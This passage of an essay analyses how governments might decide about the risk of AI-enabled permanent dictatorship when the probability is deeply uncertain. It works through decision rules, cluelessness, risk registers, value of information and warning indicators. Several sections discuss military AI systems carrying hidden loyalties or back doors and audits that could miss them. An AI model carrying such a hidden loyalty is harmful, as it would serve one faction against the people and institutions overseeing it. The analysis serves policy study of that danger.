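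The limits of a range also need justifying. If the evidence can't support a probability of 0.3%, it is hard to see how it supports a lower limit of exactly 0.003%. Making the range as wide as possible doesn't help, because it can stop a person from learning. However strong the evidence, some starting opinions are so extreme that it would barely change them, and a range that includes every starting opinion never narrows. A range is an honest way to report weak evidence, but choosing one still takes judgment.

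### One policy under several rules

Suppose a policy costs 1 unit and halves the risk of a loss of 1,000 units. If the risk is *p*, the expected loss is 1,000*p* without the policy and 1 + 500*p* with it. The two are equal when *p* is 0.2%.

| | If the risk is 0.003% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the policy | 0.03 | 100 |
| Expected loss with the policy | 1.015 | 51 |
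| Better choice | Reject, by about 1 | Adopt, by 49 |

A minister who still wanted a single number could take the middle of the range, but the result depends on how she calculates it. The ordinary midpoint is about 5%, and at that probability the policy is well worth adopting. The geometric mean is about 0.17%, and at that probability it is not quite worth adopting. If she spreads her belief evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, her average is about 1.2% and she should adopt the policy, but the even spread is itself an assumption.

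Economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maximin expected utility in 1989. Under this rule, a decision-maker calculates each option's expected value using the probability in the range that is least favourable to that option, then picks the option with the highest result. The worst expected loss is 51 with the policy and 100 without it, so the minister adopts the policy. The rule also explains why Ellsberg's players prefer the first urn, since the least favourable probability of winning is 50% with the first urn and 0 with the second.

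John Harsanyi had objected to a cruder form of maximin that considers only the worst outcome. Under that rule, someone with a tedious job in New York would have to refuse a much better one in Chicago because the plane might crash. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version avoids this result when good crash statistics keep the range of probabilities narrow. The range for permanent dictatorship is wide, so Harsanyi's objection still largely applies.

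Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that people should weigh the worst case against the best. If the worst case gets weight *α* and the best gets 1 − *α*, the minister adopts the policy when

49*α* > 0.985(1 − *α*),

which means whenever *α* is above about 2%. Only an extreme optimist would reject it.

Permissive rules, which the philosopher Isaac Levi defended, allow any option that is best under at least one probability in the range. Rejecting the policy is best if the probability is below 0.2% and adopting it is best if the probability is higher, so the minister may do either. She doesn't have to assume anything the evidence can't support, but the rule doesn't help her choose.

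Minimax regret, a rule from the statistician Leonard Savage, picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. An option's regret at a given probability is its expected loss minus that of the best option at that probability. The greatest regret is about 1 if she adopts the policy and 49 if she doesn't, so she adopts it.

Three of the four rules favour the policy, but this is weaker support than it sounds. The policy saves 500*p*, and in a choice between two such options each of the three firm rules gives the same answer as some single probability from the range:

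| Rule | Probability it amounts to using | Highest cost it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | 10% | 50 |
| Minimax regret | About 5% | About 25 |
| Hurwicz, half the weight on the worst case | About 5% | About 25 |
| Hurwicz, a tenth of the weight on the worst case | About 1% | About 5 |
| Permissive | Any in the range | Anything from 0.015 to 50 |

The decision depends mostly on the top of the range. If the minister lowered it from 10% to 0.3%, maximin would still favor the policy, because the worst loss would be 2.5 with it and 3 without it, but minimax regret would favor rejecting it. One alarmed adviser whose estimate is included in the range can therefore determine whether the policy is adopted.

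Another oddity of minimax regret is that adding an option the minister rejects can change her choice between the other two. If the policy cost 30 instead of 1, its greatest regret would be about 30, against 20 for doing nothing, so she would do nothing. But if she could also choose a second policy, which cost 65 and removed the risk completely, doing nothing would be 35 units worse than that policy when the risk is 10%. The greatest regrets would then be 35 for doing nothing, 30 for the first policy and 65 for the second, so she would adopt the first.

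### When the policy could itself bring tyranny

So far the policy costs money and does no other harm. But it might create an agency with the power to inspect every military AI system, and an ambitious official could capture that agency. Let *q* be the added chance of a tyranny that would not otherwise have happened. The policy's net benefit is then

500*p* − 1,000*q* − 1.

Suppose a minister is sure the risk is at least 1%, so her range runs from 1% to 10%. If *q* is zero, adopting the policy gains between 4 and 49 units, and every rule recommends it. If she doubts the remedy enough that *q* could be anything up to 1%, the result runs from a loss of 6 units to a gain of 49. The rules then no longer all recommend the policy, because a permissive rule allows her to adopt or reject it.

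The firm rules still give an answer. With the original range for *p*, minimax regret favours the policy until the upper limit on *q* reaches about 4.8%, and maximin favours it until the limit reaches about 4.9%. But the decision then depends on the most pessimistic guess about *q*, and the evidence about *q* is even weaker than the evidence about *p*.

Philosophers call this kind of predicament cluelessness. Greaves, in a 2016 paper of that name, distinguished a simple form from a complex one. Helping a stranger across the road illustrates the simple form. It delays some traffic, which may change which children people conceive, and one of those children could become a tyrant. The delay could just as easily prevent a tyrant's birth. There is no reason to expect either outcome more than the other, so it is reasonable to ignore both.

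In complex cases, there are real arguments on each side and no good way to weigh them. For example, inspectors might find hidden loyalties in military software, but they would also learn more than anyone else about how to hide them. These effects are not symmetric, so there is no reason to think they cancel out.

Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that if donors have imprecise credences about the distant effects of their actions and follow a permissive decision rule, they may not be required to prefer a charity that prevents malaria to one that grants wishes to sick children. Preventing malaria changes how many people live and how their countries develop, and nobody knows whether the effects over thousands of years are good. The problem is worse for a policy against permanent dictatorship, since nearly all of its value lies in those distant effects.

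Someone who insists on a single credence can always rank her options by expected value, but the ranking may change with the next argument she hears. Cluelessness isn't a reason to do nothing, since the distant effects of doing nothing are equally unclear.

It makes more sense to design policies that clearly add little danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) recommend in *AI-Enabled Coups* that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Using more suppliers creates more places to insert a back door, but each back door would control less of the military's AI. It is much harder to explain convincingly how such a rule could cause a tyranny than how a powerful new agency could.

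### Likelihood bands and reasonable worst cases

Government risk analysts use simpler methods. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government places sudden risks in five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. A band is a modest kind of imprecise probability, because officials only have to agree that the figure lies inside it. The bands cover the next two years for malicious risks and five for accidents and natural hazards, because malicious threats can change faster. Officials also score each risk's impact from 1 to 5, and panels of outside experts challenge the results. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen gets a likelihood of 5–25% and the highest impact score.

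Officials base these scores on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after they exclude highly unlikely extremes. This resembles maximin, except that officials first decide which cases are too unlikely to count. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, departments and local resilience forums use the scenarios to write their response plans.

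The method suits floods better than permanent tyranny. At a constant rate, 80,000 Hours' 0.3% per century is about 0.006% over two years, and 0.003% per century is about 0.00006%. Both fall in the lowest band, as does a risk of 0.19%, which is about thirty times the first and three thousand times the second. Davidson's 10% over 30 years for the United States is about 0.7% over two years, which falls in the second band. Excluding highly unlikely extremes might also remove permanent dictatorship and leave something milder, such as a disputed election. The impact scale stops at 5, so the score would not show that the country could never recover.

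### Whether official registers cover the risk

None of the UK government's accounts of its 2026 National Risk Register mentions lasting authoritarian rule through AI. The closest entry is a new one on interference in democratic processes. It covers attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of candidates and voters, leaks of stolen information and foreign interference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. All of these could help a would-be autocrat, but the entry doesn't cover a permanent regime that would make elections pointless.

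Officials treat AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that does gradual damage. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a chapter on AI that covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, lost jobs and an AI arms race. Its chapter on technology companies warns that dominant firms could threaten to relocate unless governments cut taxes and regulation, which might weaken government control. That would fall far short of a company seizing power, and neither chapter discusses lasting authoritarian rule.

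The science and technology department keeps a second register. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026) replied that the department's own AI risk register covers "the full spectrum of AI risks" and includes such scenarios. He didn't mention coups or dictatorship. Loss of control is nearly the opposite danger, since a dictator would have to keep control of his AI systems. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* comes slightly closer to dictatorship, with a scenario in which authoritarian states are among many owners of moderately capable AI, but the scenario describes 2030, not lasting rule.

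We can't tell from the public documents what officials discuss in private. When the UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) in July, it described the register as the external version of a fuller security assessment. The register leaves out some highly sensitive risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for an earlier edition, the assessment aims to cover a representative set of risks rather than every risk, so that planners can prepare for the consequences that many emergencies share.

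That approach assumes a working government will be there to respond. If the danger comes from the head of government, his own officials are poorly placed to list it, and he would lead any response they planned. A parliamentary committee or an independent auditor would be better placed to maintain the entry.

### Testing a policy against many futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making. Analysts test a proposed policy in a model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions under which it fails, redesign it to cope with them, and test it again. The aim is a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Water agencies in the American West have used the method to plan for uncertain changes in climate.

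A very small version shows the idea. The policy still costs 1 unit and the loss is still 1,000. It might cut the risk by half or only by a tenth, and it might add no danger of its own or add 0.1 percentage points. The net benefit in each of twelve futures is:

| Risk without the policy | Halves it, adds no danger | Halves it, adds 0.1 points | Cuts a tenth, adds no danger | Cuts a tenth, adds 0.1 points |
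|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.3% | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| 10% | +49 | +48 | +9 | +8 |

At a risk of 0.3%, the policy is worthwhile only if it works well and adds no danger. Its designers can therefore work on meeting those two conditions, perhaps by letting courts overrule the inspectors. Many planners would accept the policy without a probability estimate, because it loses at most 2 units and may gain 49.

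The policy succeeds in five of the twelve futures, but that fraction isn't its probability of success, because the analyst chose which futures to include. Adding more low-risk rows would make the policy look worse. Analysts of a river basin can at least rely on a tested model of how water flows, but forecasters of world politics have no comparable model.

Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments thinking about AGI to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of debating exact probabilities. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. This is good advice as long as preparations are cheap, but when the budget can't cover every scenario, planners have to decide which to leave out, which is hard without some view of which are more likely.

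### A precautionary principle for catastrophes

Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, regulators should restrict a dangerous activity until somebody proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects this version because every choice, including regulation, carries risks, so the principle would forbid them all. He accepts a narrower version, in which regulators may take special care to avoid a catastrophic worst outcome when nobody can reliably say how likely it is, provided they count the costs and dangers of the precautions themselves.

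The original policy passes this test easily, because it costs a thousandth of the loss and adds no danger. The version with an inspection agency is harder to judge. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 1999 that if a merely possible catastrophe justifies a precaution, someone can always describe a catastrophe that the precaution might cause. Sunstein's conditions partly answer this, but they require regulators to compare two dangers without being able to estimate either.

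Other critics doubt that people are ever completely ignorant of a probability. The minister may be unable to defend 0.3%, but she would surely reject 90%. Defenders of expected value think that if she can rule out some probabilities, she should use her best guess, however rough.

Rulers can also abuse precaution, for example to claim exclusive control of military AI, and Sunstein's principle gives no special reason to suspect them. The principle better supports limits on power, such as requiring several officials to approve an order to autonomous weapons, though these limits could slow wartime decisions.

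### What it is worth to find out more

Before choosing, the minister could pay for research. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing the answer, which is zero if no answer would change her choice.

To calculate it she needs some credences, so assume that she thinks the risk is either 0.003% or 10%, and gives the higher figure a 1% chance. Her average is about 0.1%, which is below break-even, and without research she rejects the policy. Perfect research has a 1% chance of revealing the high risk, in which case she adopts the policy and gains 49. The research is therefore worth

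0.01 × 49 = 0.49 units.

If she gives the higher figure a 10% chance, her average is about 1%, and without research she adopts the policy. Research is then worth about 0.89 units, because it has a 90% chance of showing that she can skip the policy and save its cost. Research on this question can never be worth more than about 1 unit to her, because she could adopt the policy for that amount. If she were sure that the risk was at least 1%, research into the exact figure would be worth nothing, because no answer would change her decision.

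When a safeguard is cheap, a long debate about the probability may cost more than the safeguard itself. The debate is worth having before a government adopts an expensive or dangerous policy. Research on the probability would also be worth more if many governments could use the results. No study is perfect, though, and the risk of a false alarm or false reassurance reduces its value.

### Keeping options open

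There is a further reason to wait for evidence when a choice is hard to undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if people will learn more later, an irreversible project needs a larger expected benefit to justify it, because going ahead gives up the chance to act on what they learn.

Suppose an army can install a new AI command system now and gain 10 units. With probability *r*, the system is secretly loyal to someone who will use it to seize permanent power, a loss of 1,000 units. The army could instead spend 1 unit on an audit that reliably finds any such loyalty. Installing now has an expected value of 10 − 1,000*r*. Auditing first has an expected value of 10(1 − *r*) − 1, since the army gives up the system if the system fails the audit. Auditing is better whenever *r* is above about 0.1%, even if installing now also has a positive expected value, as it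 does when *r* is 0.5%.

An audit that misses a well-hidden loyalty results in a loss of 1 unit and gives false confidence. Delay can also remove options, because a rival might install its own system first or a leader might use the time to gain control of the auditors. Davidson and colleagues argue that safeguards have to be in place by the time AI can give real help with a coup, which means preparation must start now. If they are right, a government that waits for a better estimate of the danger could get that estimate too late to act on it.

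A temporary safeguard can protect against the danger while limiting how long a bad law lasts. For example, a law could require audits for ten years and then expire unless parliament renews it. This approach suits a danger that research can clarify within ten years. However, a hostile parliament could let the law lapse when it is most needed.

### Warning signs and their limits

Waiting makes sense only if people know what to watch for. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns of AI that is openly or secretly loyal to one leader, and of a small group gaining exclusive access to the most powerful systems. The indicators Davidson gave in his Future of Life Institute interview mostly follow from these dangers, though he came up with them on the spot and said he didn't have "an amazing answer".

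He would watch how far the leading AI company is ahead of its rivals and openly available models, and whether companies share their best systems with other trusted institutions, including political parties. He would also watch the revenue of individual AI companies, how far governments and armies have automated their work, and how strong the rules are against using that automation to break the law. Parliaments and courts should be able to see how companies and the executive use dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design. He would also track censorship, surveillance and the standard measures of democratic health, such as fair elections and a free press.

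Davidson's 10% estimate rests largely on his view that AI will improve quickly under weak checks, not on these signs. None of these signs can reveal a well-hidden loyalty in an AI system. A country could have several evenly matched AI companies and an active parliament while all of one company's systems secretly obeyed its chief executive.

A pilot index published in 2026 scores 27 countries on how exposed they are to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. Its designers picked five pressures that have often come before authoritarian rule: economic inequality, polluted information, divided elites, weak state capacity and polarisation. They collected 29 indicators about AI and 88 about democracy in general. Denmark was safest, with a score of 86.2, and China was most exposed, with 28.6.

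The ten safest countries are all liberal democracies, partly because the designers added the general indicators so that autocracies would score worse for the same level of AI. The rankings also depend on how the scores are combined. New Zealand ranks tenth with an ordinary average of the five pressures and nineteenth with a geometric mean, because polarisation is its weak point. The index leaves out AI systems that work directly for a head of government, the route that worries Davidson most. Nobody has yet been able to check whether countries with low scores go on to lose their democracies.

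The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) lowers a country's score if researchers find credible public reports that its government has used AI in ways that threaten human rights, the rule of law or democracy. Their reference is the set of uses that the EU's AI Act classes as unacceptable. The index acknowledges that countries with weak civil society may hide their abuses, while open countries may look worse because people there can report them. A sudden fall in reported abuse could therefore mean that a government has stopped the abuse or silenced the people who would report it.

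Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking slower forecasts of AI progress if AI completes multi-week software projects without help or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

| Sign | Why people chose it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| One AI project far ahead of the rest | Exclusive access would help a small group seize power | Whether anyone in the group wants to |
| Army or government AI that obeys one leader | It removes people who might refuse orders | Loyalties that someone has hidden |
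| A low score on the backsliding index | The five pressures have preceded authoritarian rule | Whether AI will cause it, or how long it would last |
| Documented government misuse of AI | It records real conduct | Misuse that nobody reports |
| AI automates most AI research | Other dangerous abilities could follow quickly | Who will control them |

None of these signs says much about whether a dictatorship would last for centuries.

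A sign can still change a decision. The minister who gives a 1% chance to the 10% risk and 99% to the 0.003% risk initially rejects the policy. She then learns that the army is buying AI that obeys only the president. If she thinks this is five times as likely in the high-risk case, the odds in favour of that case rise from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 4.8%. Her average risk rises to about 0.48%, which makes the policy worth adopting. Evidence only twice as likely in the high-risk case would have been just enough to change her decision.

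The factor of five is her own judgment. A company that pulls ahead of its rivals will probably also earn more than they do, so she should avoid counting its lead and its revenue as independent warnings. She should also decide in advance which signs would make her act, because she may be under pressure to explain them away once they appear. One of those signs should be that the evidence is no longer published, since a leader who plans to seize power has good reason to withhold it.
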